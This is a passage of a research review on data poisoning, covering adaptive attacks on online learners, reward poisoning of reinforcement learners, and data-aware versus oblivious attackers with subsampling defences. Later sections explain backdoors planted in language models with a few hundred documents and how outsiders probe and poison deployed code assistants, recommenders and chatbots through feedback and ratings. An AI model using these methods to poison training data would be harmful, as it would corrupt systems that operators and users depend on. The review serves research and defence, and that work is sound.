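The greedy attacker minimises the cost of the current step. Suppose it moves an incoming number outwards by 1 unit, at a perturbation cost of 1. The nearer centre moves outwards by only 0.01, and its squared distance from the target falls from 1 to about 0.98. Multiplied by λ, this reduction offsets only 0.2 of the perturbation cost. Because the greedy attacker counts only this immediate benefit, its best move is about 0.1 units, which has a perturbation cost of 0.01 and a benefit of 0.02. Such small moves hardly slow the centres' drift.

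But the centre keeps most of each shift. Later numbers reduce the shift by about 0.5% a step on average, since each centre receives about half of them, and discounting reduces the saving by another 1% a step. Added up over all later steps, the initial saving of 0.2 grows to about 13. This rough calculation holds the rest of the attack fixed, but it shows why a much larger change is worthwhile.

The two planning attackers made larger changes. They altered the data heavily in the early steps to push the centres quickly to −3 and +3, and then needed only smaller changes to hold them there. Replanning achieved 99.6% of the clairvoyant attacker's reduction in cost.

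Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten streams of 300 steps made from real datasets, five for a classifier and five for clustering. On all ten, the greedy attacker did only slightly better than no attack. On seven, the replanning attacker planned 80 steps ahead and matched the clairvoyant attacker. On the other three, a limit on computing time cut its horizon to 20 steps; its results fell between those of greedy and full planning, and the pre-trained policy did better. In most of the classifier tests, the planners' total cost rose above that of no attack during the first 50 steps but was lower later.

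Knowing the exact future gave the attacker little advantage, partly because every data point in the streams was drawn independently from one fixed distribution, so the past was a good guide to the future. The mail that a spam filter sees keeps changing, so an attacker who assumes next month will resemble last month could fall further behind a clairvoyant one.

### What the attacker loses by estimating the data

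Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound on the cost of not knowing the data distribution. Let ε measure the difference between the attacker's estimate and the true distribution, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they don't overlap. Let C_max be the highest possible cost of one step. An attacker who plans perfectly for the estimated distribution then pays at most

γ · C_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

more than one who plans perfectly for the true distribution. If the data come from a finite set of possible points, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of points the attacker has observed. Watching four times as much data halves it.

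The 2020 version describes this as the regret from not knowing the true data sequence. However, the ideal attacker in the theorem knows only the distribution, not which points will come next, so the bound doesn't cover the whole gap to an attacker who knows the full sequence.

The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99, it equals 9,900 × C_max × ε, but the total cost can never exceed 100 × C_max, so the bound guarantees nothing until ε falls below about 0.01. If the data come from 1,000 possible points, the attacker would need about 14 million observations before the theorem gives any useful guarantee with 95% confidence. The attackers in the real-data tests started with 1,000 observations, so the evidence that they nearly match a clairvoyant attacker comes from the experiments, not the proof.

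### A greedy attacker that kept up

In *Attacks on Online Learners*, Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) appear to reach the opposite conclusion, finding that their greedy attacks performed nearly as well as the clairvoyant attacker.

Their attacker changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. The labels are numbers. A "teacher" model supplies the correct label y for each input, a target model supplies the label y* that the attacker would prefer, and the learner, or "student", trains on a blend of the two:

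y† = (1 − a)·y + a·y*

The attacker chooses a for each batch of data, where a = 0 leaves the label correct and a = 1 replaces it completely with the attacker's label. As before, the attacker's objective penalizes both the distance between the student and the target and the size of the label change. C is the weight on the label-change penalty, so a lower C means a stronger attack.

The greedy attacker of Margiotta and colleagues minimises the current perturbation cost plus a weight γ̃ times the nefarious cost at the next step. While the student is still training on clean data, the attacker simulates many attacks and picks the γ̃ that works best in the long run. For a linear student that trains on large batches of standardised inputs, the best value is D/η, where D is the number of inputs and η is the learning rate. In the main tests D was 10 and η was 0.2, so the attacker gave the next step's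 nefarious cost 50 times the weight of the current perturbation cost.

That number is also roughly how many steps a shift in this student's parameters lasts, so the weight stands in for all the later steps that an attacker with no calibration ignores. In the clustering test, the greedy attacker gave the next model a weight of 1, although by the rough calculation above, a lasting shift reduced the total cost by about 67 times as much as it reduced the immediate cost. In the classifier tests, Zhang and colleagues define the running cost using the model before the new point changes it, so a strictly greedy attacker would have no reason to change anything.

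"Greedy" refers to different attackers in the two papers. The calibrated attacker has already planned in simulation and stores the result as a single number. It also faces an easier test. Margiotta and colleagues score attacks after the student has settled, so the heavy early poisoning that set the planners apart in the clustering test hardly counts. In both papers, an attacker who ignores lasting effects does badly. The 2023 results also show that accounting for those effects can take little computation.

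The evidence that greedy attacks do almost as well as clairvoyant ones covers only the simplest models. Margiotta and colleagues compared the two on a linear model and on a perceptron, which is a linear model with a curved output. For a two-layer network, the clairvoyant calculation was too hard, so nobody knows how close the greedy attack came to the best possible result.

### Seeing the data and seeing the model

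Margiotta and colleagues also tested a constant attack, in which the attacker chooses a beforehand by simulation and uses it at every step without observing the student. The clustering test did not include this kind of sustained attacker. The constant attack had the highest cost of all the attacks they tested, while the greedy attack had the second lowest, after the clairvoyant attack.

Their formulas for the linear student help explain the difference. With C = 1 and the same a for every label in a batch, the greedy attacker gets these long-run averages:

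| Batch size | Distance moved towards the target | Average label change a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 55% | 0.45 |
| Very large | 50% | 0.50 |

With one example per batch, the attacker moves the student further while changing the labels less. Some examples influence the student much more than others, and the attacker can save the large label changes for those. In a large batch, these differences average out. If the attacker can choose a separate value of *a* for each label, the student moves 75% of the way at any batch size.

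With very large batches, the best long-run action is the constant 1/(C + 1), which an attacker who knows C could use without observing anything. This suggests that much of the greedy attacker's advantage comes from seeing each example before poisoning it, and less from watching the student, whose parameters change little once it has settled. But the constant attacker saw neither the examples nor the student, so the experiment can't show how much each contributes. Theorists have proved that watching the learner helps against some reinforcement learners, but these results don't establish the same for ordinary classifiers.

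If the attacker can poison only a fraction ρ of each large batch, the penalty for changing labels effectively rises from C to C/ρ. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the student moves 9% of the way to the target instead of 50%. This assumes the attacker doesn't know about the clean data and so doesn't compensate for it. Bose and colleagues also let the attacker poison only some of the points, and they further restrict the poison to a set of allowed values.

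### A sudden collapse in accuracy

The teacher-student analysis also shows that accuracy can be a poor warning sign. Suppose the attacker wants the student to give the opposite answer to the teacher on every input. If the student has moved a fraction d of the way to that target, its weights are (1 − 2d) times the teacher's. Every prediction therefore has the correct sign until d reaches one half, and every prediction is wrong once d passes it.

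With very large batches, d settles at 1/(C + 1), so accuracy collapses at C = 1. At C = 1.1 the student has moved 48% of the way and makes no errors, while at C = 0.9 it has moved 53% and gets everything wrong. An operator who tracked only accuracy would see no sign of the attack until it had nearly succeeded. Smaller batches add random fluctuations and make the drop more gradual.

Margiotta and colleagues saw a similar collapse on real images. They attacked a logistic regression classifier and LeNet, a small network, on handwritten 1s and 7s, and two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on pictures of cats and dogs. All four lost accuracy abruptly once the attack passed a critical strength. However, the operator trained only the last layer of VGG11 and ResNet18 during the attack, and the LeNet results come from single runs.

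In all this work the learner follows a fixed rule and only the attacker plans. Hu and Duan let the learner plan as well, which turns the control problem into a zero-sum game. They call an attack "frequent" if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total number of tasks, and "unbounded" if the size of the disturbances grows at least in proportion to time.

### Tests on larger models

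These victim models are tiny by current standards. Wang and Chaudhuri's image classifiers had 50 input features, and Zhang and colleagues reduced all their data to 30 or fewer. Planning also quickly gets harder as the model grows, because the model's parameters are part of the state. Margiotta and colleagues couldn't give their reinforcement-learning attacker all the parameters of a two-layer network with 100 hidden units, so they gave it only those of the last layer.

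An attacker can aim for immediate damage at each step instead of planning many steps ahead. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) tests this on a convolutional image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker sees the network's current parameters but not the batch of clean images it is about to train on, so it estimates that batch's effect using a separate set of similar images. At each step, the attacker chooses a harmful direction for the next update, then searches for images whose gradients push the network that way. This resembles the gradient matching used against the otter photo, except that the attacker makes a new match for every update.

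When poison made up 1% of each batch and the network trained with plain gradient descent, three of four runs diverged, leaving the model useless. Against Adam, a popular method that rescales each update, the same attack only slowed training. With 10% poison, the network's best accuracy fell from 67.1% to 65.7%, and reaching that peak took 10 passes over the data instead of 4. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute this to the rescaling, which they say prevents abrupt divergence. The update rule matters here, just as the learning rate mattered in Wang and Chaudhuri's work. A small vision transformer, another kind of image network, was also vulnerable, but the attack needed more poison and was far less successful.

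The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage comes from adapting. Fresh poison at 1% of every batch adds up to about half the size of the training set over the planned 50 passes, so this attacker has a much larger budget than one who poisons 1% of a fixed dataset once. The experiment also didn't include a one-shot attacker with the same total budget. Bouaziz and colleagues suggest limiting how often the attacker can make new poison.

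The 2025 and 2026 experiments on large language models use poison fixed in advance. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and scattered the poisoned documents at random through the data. As few as 250 documents planted a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. For the largest model, this was 0.00016% of the training text.

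Souly and colleagues also tested whether timing matters, using Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies from different stages of training. They took copies from after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of the 143,000 training steps and trained each on ten batches of poison, with the same learning rate. The poison taught a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German after the trigger. All three copies had learned it well after four batches. With the original learning rates, which were higher at the earlier stages, the copies needed roughly the same number of batches, though the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

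This differs from Wang and Chaudhuri's streams, where position mattered a great deal, but the two tests measure different things. Souly and colleagues measured success immediately after the poison, before later data could weaken its effect. A backdoor also only needs to change the model's behaviour on inputs with the trigger, which clean data rarely or never contain. An attacker who wants errors on ordinary inputs has to counteract almost every clean example.

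Timing did affect how precise the backdoor was. Right after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched language in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training quickly removed most of these mistaken responses, so earlier poison may produce a backdoor that is harder to detect. Spreading out the poison also helped when batches contained a lot of it. The model needed more poisoned samples in total to learn the backdoor when half of a batch was poisoned than when a tenth was. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of separate updates. An attacker who can keep adding poison could benefit from spreading it out, even without observing the model.

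Other recent work on large models also inserts poison on a preset schedule. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026) plants backdoors in models trained on DNA sequences, including Evo 2. One of its schedules spaces the poison evenly, and another makes it denser as training goes on, so that three quarters of it arrives in the second half. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) inserts poison into language models' training data at a constant rate, while the learning rate rises and then falls to a tenth of its peak.

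None of these attackers changes the plan after seeing how the model responds. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists poisoning of incrementally updated models as future work, including accumulative poisoning, where each addition of poisoned data shifts the model a little. The planning attacks of Zhang and colleagues therefore remain untested on large models, with evidence only from small experiments.

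## When watching the learner helps, in theory

None of the experiments so far isolates what an attacker gains from watching the learner. Theorists have studied the question more directly, but their answers seem to conflict. In reinforcement learning, an attacker who watches the learner can succeed in time polynomial in the size of the problem, while a fixed attack may need exponential time. In one standard statistical task, an attacker who sees the training data can almost always succeed, while one who doesn't will almost always fail. But according to a later theorem, seeing the data gives an attacker almost no advantage if the defender can collect more data.

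### Changing an agent's rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward often comes from users. A recommender may count clicks, and a chatbot may estimate from each reply whether the user is pleased. Users can poison the training by giving false feedback. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied such attacks on Q-learning, a standard method, in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. They treated the attacks as a control problem, like the clustering attacks described earlier.

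A Q-learning agent keeps a table with a number Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation, or state, s. The number estimates how much reward the agent will collect from then on if it takes that action. After each action, the agent updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·(r + δ + γ·max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the true reward, δ is the attacker's change to it, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate is α, and γ discounts later rewards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number, but with probability ε it picks one at random to explore. The attacker can poison every step but can't change any reward by more than Δ.

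The main example is a corridor of five squares. The agent can move left or right, and each move gives a reward of −0.1. Reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent restarts on the square next to the goal. Without an attack, the agent learns to move right everywhere. The attacker wants it to do the same except at the left-hand end, where it should keep walking into the wall. The attacker tries to minimise the number of steps on which the Q-table doesn't yet give the highest values to all the actions the attacker wants.

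A non-adaptive attacker decides before training how much to change the reward for each action in each state. Zhang, Ma and colleagues construct such an attack by choosing a Q-table in which the attacker's preferred actions have the highest values, then calculating the rewards that would make this table correct. If the agent always receives those rewards, it eventually learns the attacker's table.

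The agent can't learn what to do at the wall until it gets there, which slows the attack. Once it has learned to move right, it moves left only by chance, on 5% of steps if ε = 0.1. It then needs an average of 20 steps to get one square to the left of its starting point, another 400 to get two squares away and another 7,620 to reach the wall, or about 8,000 in all. Each extra square multiplies the wait by about 19. In 1,000 simulated runs, the attack took 9,430 steps on average, which is close to this rough estimate.

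### Luring the agent to the wall

The Fast Adaptive Attack avoids this wait. The attacker reads the Q-table at every step and proceeds as follows:

1. Rank the states where the agent's behaviour matters to the attacker, starting with the farthest from the agent's starting point.
2. Reward the agent for moving towards the farthest one and punish it for moving away.
3. When the agent arrives, teach it the desired action.
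4. Move on to the next state on the list without undoing the earlier lessons.

In the corridor, the attacker lures the agent to the wall, teaches it to walk into the wall, and then teaches it to move right from each of the other squares. The order matters because if the agent learned to move right from the second square first, it would rarely reach the wall.

The attacker can also use the Q-table to calculate how large each change must be. Suppose the agent has just moved left, the entry for "right" is 0.5, and without an attack the entry for "left" would become 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.9, the attacker must add slightly more than (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.22, to the reward to make the agent prefer "left" after this single update.

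This attack cost 30.4 steps on average in the corridor. In general, Zhang, Ma and colleagues proved that its expected cost is at most

k·|S|·|A|·H / (1 − ε) + |A| / (1 − ε) · (|A|/ε)ᵏ · D

where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, k the number of states the attacker cares about and H the maximum length of an episode. D is the longest expected travel time between any two states by the best route. On a grid, both D and H can grow polynomially with the number of states. But the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ is exponential in k. With two actions and ε = 0.1, each extra target state multiplies it by 20. The whole bound is therefore polynomial only if the attacker has few targets, with k growing no faster than the logarithm of |S|.

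The attacker must also be allowed to make large changes, because the proof assumes that the limit Δ never constrains the attack. In the corridor, this required Δ = 1, equal to the reward for reaching the goal. The fixed attack that took 9,430 steps had a limit of only 0.2, so comparing it with the 30.4-step result is not entirely fair.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack under equal limits, using TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to search for better versions of each. At Δ = 1, the best adaptive attack took only 13 steps, while the fixed attacks they found were still slow. At Δ = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than fixed ones. When Δ is below 0.0069, neither kind can make the agent keep the attacker's policy in the long run.

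### How firmly the exponential gap is established

The paper's abstract states that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", but the theorem is weaker. It shows that the cost of one particular non-adaptive attack is at most of order L⁵, where L is roughly how long the agent takes to try every action in every state. L can grow exponentially with the number of states, but an upper bound can't show that an attack is slow, and this one doesn't cover other non-adaptive attacks.

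The rest of the case comes from experiments on corridors of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states, with Δ = 2. The cost of the best fixed attack that TD3 found grew roughly exponentially with the corridor's length, while the cost of the adaptive attacks grew only linearly, which is better than their bound. But TD3 may have missed good fixed attacks. When it searched for adaptive attacks from scratch on the 6-state and 12-state corridors and on a 10 × 10 grid, it never found one that achieved all the targets, although the Fast Adaptive Attack achieved them.

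The experiments also leave out the blind sustained attacker, which changes its attack during training without seeing the learner's Q-table. The non-adaptive attacker they do test must react to a given move in the same way throughout training. A blind attacker with a fixed schedule could, for example, reward the agent for going left for the first 50 steps and then switch to teaching it to go right. It would sometimes switch too early or too late, but it might achieve much of the adaptive attacker's gain. The results therefore show the combined value of watching the learner and changing the attack during training.

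### Seeing the data before poisoning it

Some attackers can see the training data but not the learner. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, by Deng, Garg and colleagues, compares a data-aware attacker, who sees the clean dataset before adding poison, with a data-oblivious one, who knows the data distribution but not which examples the learner drew.

Their task is feature selection, which means finding out which of many measurements affect an outcome. For example, researchers might look for genes that influence how severe a disease becomes, while a drug company wants them to pick an irrelevant gene that its medicine targets. The researchers use Lasso, which chooses the weights θ that minimise

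(1/n)·‖Y − Xθ‖² + (2λ/n)·(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|)

X contains n rows of data with d features each, and Y contains the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weighted features predict the outcomes. The second term penalises large weights and sets the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. Lasso selects the features with nonzero weights. The attacker adds k rows of limited size and wins if the selection changes.

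Suppose there are a great many irrelevant features, all of them random noise. In any given dataset, one of them will probably match the outcomes so well that Lasso almost selects it. A data-aware attacker can find this feature and add a few rows that make Lasso select it. A data-oblivious attacker knows that such a feature probably exists but can't tell which one it is, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely. The size limit on the rows prevents the attacker from boosting them all.

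Deng and colleagues proved that this gap can be almost as wide as possible. For any number of poisoned rows, there is a version of the task in which every data-oblivious attacker fails at least, say, 99% of the time, while a data-aware attacker succeeds at least 99% of the time.

They then simulated the task with 300 rows and 500,000 features. Both attackers added the same kind of row, with a 1 for the chosen feature, 0 for the others and an outcome of 1. The attackers differed only in which feature they chose, but the data-oblivious attacker needed far more rows on average. On two real gene datasets, even an attacker who saw half of the data couldn't identify the most vulnerable feature. On images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy, seeing a smaller share of the data was enough to help.

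In a second experiment, on classification, Deng and colleagues drew 1,000 random points in a plane and labelled each by which side of a random line it fell on. The learner had to find the line. They ran 20 trials for each poisoning budget from 0% to 20%. The data-aware attacker added many copies of one mislabelled point, placed to make the learner rotate its line. The resulting error grew in proportion to the budget. Three data-oblivious strategies, all based on random points with random labels, had no consistent effect.

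This is weaker evidence for the value of seeing the dataset. The formula for the mislabelled point uses only the direction of the true line and the budget, so an attacker who estimated the line from other data could do much the same. The data-oblivious attackers also did not try to choose harmful points.

### Removing the advantage by subsampling

The Lasso result concerns one algorithm, and a defender might be able to switch to another. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked more generally whether every algorithm that works against data-oblivious attackers has a modified version that works equally well against data-aware ones.

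They give a simple example of why the algorithm may have to change. Suppose a program receives a long list of fair coin flips and answers "yes" if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An attacker who sees the list can decide the answer by changing a few flips. An attacker who can only bias the coin beforehand has almost no influence, because the exact number of heads remains unpredictable.

The proposed modification is subsampling. If the algorithm needs n data points, the defender collects a larger number m and lets the attacker see and corrupt them. The defender then picks n of them at random and runs the original algorithm on those. The attacker can no longer tailor the poison to the exact dataset the algorithm uses, because nobody knows in advance which points it will contain.

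The 2021 paper proved that this works when the attacker can only add points. It also proved that algorithms that rely only on estimated averages over the data need no modification. Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, then proved that subsampling works for every algorithm and for all the standard types of corruption, including adding, deleting and replacing points. Their "adaptive" adversary is what Deng and colleagues call data-aware. A sufficient sample size is

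m = O(n⁴ (ln d)² / τ⁴)

where d is now the number of options the attacker has for each point. For an attacker who can only keep or delete points, d is 2. The tolerance τ limits the remaining advantage. For any yes-or-no property of the algorithm's output, such as "the model is wrong more than 10% of the time", the best data-aware attacker facing the subsampled version can make it true with at most τ more probability than the best data-oblivious attacker facing the original.

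Another coin example shows the main idea of the proof. The attacker may change half of the flips in a list, and the defender then picks two at random. A data-aware attacker can change every flip of the less common side, making the list all heads or all tails. The defender then sees two heads half the time and two tails half the time. No single biased coin produces this pattern, but a data-oblivious attacker can imitate it perfectly by first choosing at random between a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Always using whichever coin serves the attacker better does at least as well as the mixture. Blanc and Valiant proved that, after subsampling, some random mixture of data-oblivious attacks can approximately imitate any data-aware attack.

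### The cost of a larger sample

A polynomial amount of data can still be impractical. For an algorithm that needs 1,000 points, with d = 2 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ points, leaving out the unknown constant. This is only an upper bound, and much less data may be enough in practice. But some tasks do require much more data when the attacker can see it.

Blanc and Valiant consider estimating how many different items a source contains when each is equally likely to appear. With N items, a defender can take roughly √N samples and look for repeats, which appear sooner when there are fewer items. A data-aware attacker who can delete half of the sample can remove the repeats, and the defender then needs roughly N samples. For a million items, that means roughly a million samples instead of a thousand.

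In *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) found a smaller gap in a more common task, testing whether the mean of bell-curve data is zero. When 1,000 samples are enough against a data-oblivious attacker, the defender can need around 10,000 against a data-aware one, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also give strong evidence that the gap disappears if the defender is limited to algorithms that run in a reasonable time.

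The sample size in the theorem also depends on d, so the guarantee can fail if the attacker has infinitely many options for each point. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a task that a defender can solve when a data-oblivious attacker adds points, but cannot solve with any amount of data when the attacker sees the sample first. The paper calls this problem "somewhat contrived", and real data have finite precision, so the attacker's options are finite in practice.

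Subsampling may be impractical for a defender who needs to make the most of a limited dataset. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples. On clean data, the one-inclusion graph algorithm has nearly the lowest error possible. But an attacker who sees the sample and doubles its size with correctly labelled points can force an error of 25%, even in a very simple learning problem. If the attacker must choose the points without seeing the sample, the algorithm keeps its guarantee however many points they add.

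An ordinary learner that picks any rule consistent with all the data also keeps its guarantee against the data-aware attacker, because correctly labelled points can't make the true rule look wrong. On clean data, its guarantee is slightly worse than that of the best algorithms, by a logarithmic factor. Larsen and colleagues tried to find an algorithm that avoids this loss under attack, but it is still unknown whether one exists. Subsampling doesn't help because it introduces a polynomial loss, which is far larger than the logarithmic one.

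### Why the results are compatible

Deng and colleagues study the same kind of attacker as Blanc and Valiant but give the defender different options. Their Lasso result fixes the algorithm and the dataset size, while Blanc and Valiant's equivalence theorem lets the defender collect more data and subsample. Deng and colleagues point out in their 2021 paper that Lasso would withstand the data-aware attacker if it used subsampling. The attacker could still find the most vulnerable feature in the large collection, but a different feature would probably be most vulnerable in the random subsample.

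This also explains why their advice about secrecy differs. Deng and colleagues suggest that companies have a security reason to keep training data private, while Blanc and Valiant conclude that private data is not much more robust than public data. Secrecy helps an operator who runs plain Lasso on a small dataset. An operator with plenty of data can publish it and get similar protection, as long as attackers can't predict the random choice.

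The theorem doesn't cover the Q-learning attack, because the attacker sees the learner's changing state and the learner's behaviour affects the data that come next. The 2021 paper calls this a "notably different notion of adaptivity". The two settings differ in more than how much the attacker knows. Blanc and Valiant also cover an attacker who sees a stream of data arrive and corrupts occasional points knowing all the earlier ones. If the learner is deterministic, this attacker could calculate what the learner would have learned so far. But in the theorem the clean points are independent of the learner, and the defender waits for the whole sample before using any of it. In the corridor, the agent's Q-table determines which square it visits next, so the attacker can change which experiences the agent has. The agent also has to act while it learns, so it can't wait for a larger sample, and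 a random selection of its steps would still come from a path the attacker had influenced.

A spam filter falls somewhere between these cases. An organisation that trains its filter from scratch each week could collect extra mail and train on a random subsample. If that week's clean emails are independent draws from one distribution, the theorem then limits how much a spammer gains by seeing them before writing the poison. Subsampling doesn't reduce the harm from poison that works without seeing them, such as dictionary emails. If these make up 1% of the collected mail, they will make up about 1% of the subsample too.

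The data-oblivious attacker in the theorem also knows the distribution of the mail and the filter's algorithm in advance. Real spammers often know neither, but they can learn about both by watching what the filter does from week to week, and the theorem does not limit how much this helps them. If the filter updates with every email, the order of the data matters and the spammer can respond between updates, so neither the equivalence theorem nor the Q-learning result applies.

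### Training a defence against attackers who watch

In a 2025 experiment, the defender can change the learner in a setting that the equivalence theorem doesn't cover. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on many small decision tasks. The transformer learns each new task from a running record of its own actions and rewards, without changing its parameters. The attacker poisons the rewards in this record.

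In each task, the agent chooses 500 times among five options with unknown average payoffs, and the attacker can alter the reward on 40% of the steps. The non-adaptive attacker adds a fixed amount to the reward of each option. The adaptive attacker is another transformer, which reads the agent's past actions and true rewards before choosing each false reward. Sasnauskas and colleagues trained one version of the agent alongside non-adaptive attackers and another alongside adaptive ones, then compared both with Thompson sampling, a standard method with no special defence. The table shows each learner's regret (the total payoff it lost by not always choosing the best option) with 95% confidence intervals.

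| Learner | Adaptive attacker | Non-adaptive attacker | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against non-adaptive attackers | 88.1 ± 20.0 | 22.8 ± 1.6 | 13.8 ± 1.2 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 37.1 ± 6.6 | 38.0 ± 6.4 | 21.3 ± 9.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 104.2 ± 26.7 | 94.3 ± 4.8 | 9.1 ± 0.7 |

The agent that had trained only against fixed attacks lost almost four times as much to the adaptive attacker as to the non-adaptive one. Part of this gap may arise because the agent had never trained against an attacker that changes its behaviour. The agent that had trained against adaptive attackers did about equally well against both. Against Thompson sampling, the adaptive attacker's lead was well within the margin of error, perhaps because the fixed attack already did so much damage.

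Preparing for adaptive attackers made the agent worse against fixed ones, with a regret of 38.0 instead of 22.8. It may also have made the agent worse when there was no attack, though the uncertainty is large. As in the corridor, the adaptive attacker could read the agent's history and change its behaviour over time. Sasnauskas and colleagues did not test an attacker that changed on a preset schedule.

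## How attackers learn from a deployed model and feed it new data

The adaptive attackers described so far could read the learner's parameters or its full history. An outsider attacking a commercial product usually sees only the model's answers, and can't write to the training set directly. They have to use the product in a way that leaves data behind, such as a purchase history, a corrected piece of code or a thumbs-up, and hope that the operator trains on it.

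*AlignPoison* (2026) presents an attack on recommender systems. It assumes the attacker can add a small share of fake user histories to the training data, browse the full catalogue, and send the live system any history to see what it recommends. The attacker wants the system to recommend a chosen product to people whose history ends with a certain other product, the trigger. After the next retraining, the attacker can check whether the attack worked by submitting a history that ends with the trigger.

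### From one release to the next

Sun, Du and colleagues (2024), in *FDI*, describe a full cycle for code assistants, which suggest code as a programmer types. Some of these products collect users' responses to the suggestions, including corrections. The attacker opens accounts, agrees to share data and submits corrupted corrections.

Suppose an assistant gets a new model on the first of each month. In the days after a release, the attacker can learn from public documents how often the operator updates the model, what data it collects and what an account costs. These documents may not reveal which feedback the operator discards, which might include code with syntax errors or corrections that change too much of the original suggestion.

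The attacker sends harmless probes to find out which feedback is used in training. Each probe pairs an invented trigger with an invented response, and different probes test different limits. For example, one might change 25 characters of a suggestion and another 50. After the next update, the attacker enters each trigger. If the model gives the invented response, that kind of feedback was used in training, and the attacker can design the harmful samples to fit the same limits. An operator who notices a probe learns little about the attacker's real aim.

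Sun and colleagues tried this on two systems they had built, using 100 samples for each probe. One system accepted changes of 25 characters but rejected changes of 50, which matched the limit they had built in. The other accepted changes of up to 100 characters, the largest they tried. Both rejected syntax errors.

After the harmful samples enter the training data and the operator releases another model, the attacker tests again. Sun and colleagues suggest running N test queries and treating the success rate as below 1/N if the attacker's code never appears. That conclusion is too strong, because an attack that works 1% of the time would produce no hits in 100 queries about 37% of the time. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%, the attacker would need about 300 queries without a hit.

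A hit is much easier to interpret than a miss. If the assistant answers an invented trigger with the matching invented sentence, the attacker's data almost certainly caused it. A miss could mean that a filter removed the samples, that there were too few of them, or that the operator has not trained on them yet. Hits are also ambiguous when the outcome the attacker wants could happen without an attack. A product can rise in a recommender's rankings because people like it, so the attacker would have to show that it rose more than it would have without the poisoned data.

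### Why the result is hard to read

The time an attacker must wait between submitting data and seeing a result varies widely. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a fast case. Cursor, a code editor company, trains its Composer model on users' responses to the model's work. It can release a new version as often as every five hours, which could give an attacker several results a day. But each version draws on billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from user interactions, and the training signal is so noisy that Cursor needs large batches to see any progress. Cursor also tests each version for regressions before release.

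Other users' data also dilute the poison, though backdoors suffer less from this because clean feedback rarely contains the trigger.

The operator's own experiments also make it harder for an attacker to tell whether poisoning has worked. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the edit suggestions in its Copilot assistant. It varies the training data, the training method and the underlying model, and uses language models to filter out ambiguous samples. It then tests candidates offline, with staff, and in A/B experiments, where different users get different models. An attacker whose data went into a rejected candidate would see no effect. During an A/B experiment, the same test could succeed from one account and fail from another.

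Even an operator can struggle to explain why a model changed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that turned out to be sycophantic, or too eager to please. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but that together they may have contributed to the problem. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal. This was not an attack, and OpenAI knew exactly what it had changed, whereas an outsider would have seen only that the model behaved differently.

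Operators can also make it harder for attackers to learn from testing a classifier. Bursztein advises them to reveal as little as possible to people who probe it, delay what they do reveal, and limit how often anyone can test. He notes that limits on each account and internet address have helped create a black market in accounts and addresses.

### Practising on a copy

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) reviews several attacks on recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to learn from feedback. In PoisonRec, the attacker injects fake data, receives a reward based on its effect, and adjusts the next attempt. CopyAttack measures the effect through "spy users", accounts whose recommendations the attacker can see.

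Reinforcement learning is difficult for an attacker because it needs many attempts. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020) points out that a real attacker can't make the operator retrain, and that operators generally limit how often anyone can get feedback. If an attacker needed 1,000 attempts and the recommender retrained weekly, learning the attack would take 19 years. At Cursor's fastest retraining pace, it would take about seven months.

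With LOKI, the paper's own attack, the attacker avoids this wait by practising on a local simulator of the recommender. LOKI saves more time by estimating how each fake history would affect the simulator instead of retraining it. Because the attacker adapts to the simulator, they don't need feedback from the real system and can attack it in one shot. Like the poison for images, the attack works only if the simulator resembles the real system closely enough.

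### Poisoning a chatbot through ratings

Chatbot users often can't correct the model's text, only rate it thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so their feedback can only encourage or discourage something the model has already written. In a 2025 experiment (write-up revised in 2026), researchers found that an attacker can still add poison by putting a false statement in the prompt. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between the false statement and an ordinary one, then upvotes the false one or downvotes the ordinary one. If the operator trains on these ratings, the model may start to prefer the false statement even when a later user asks a plain question.

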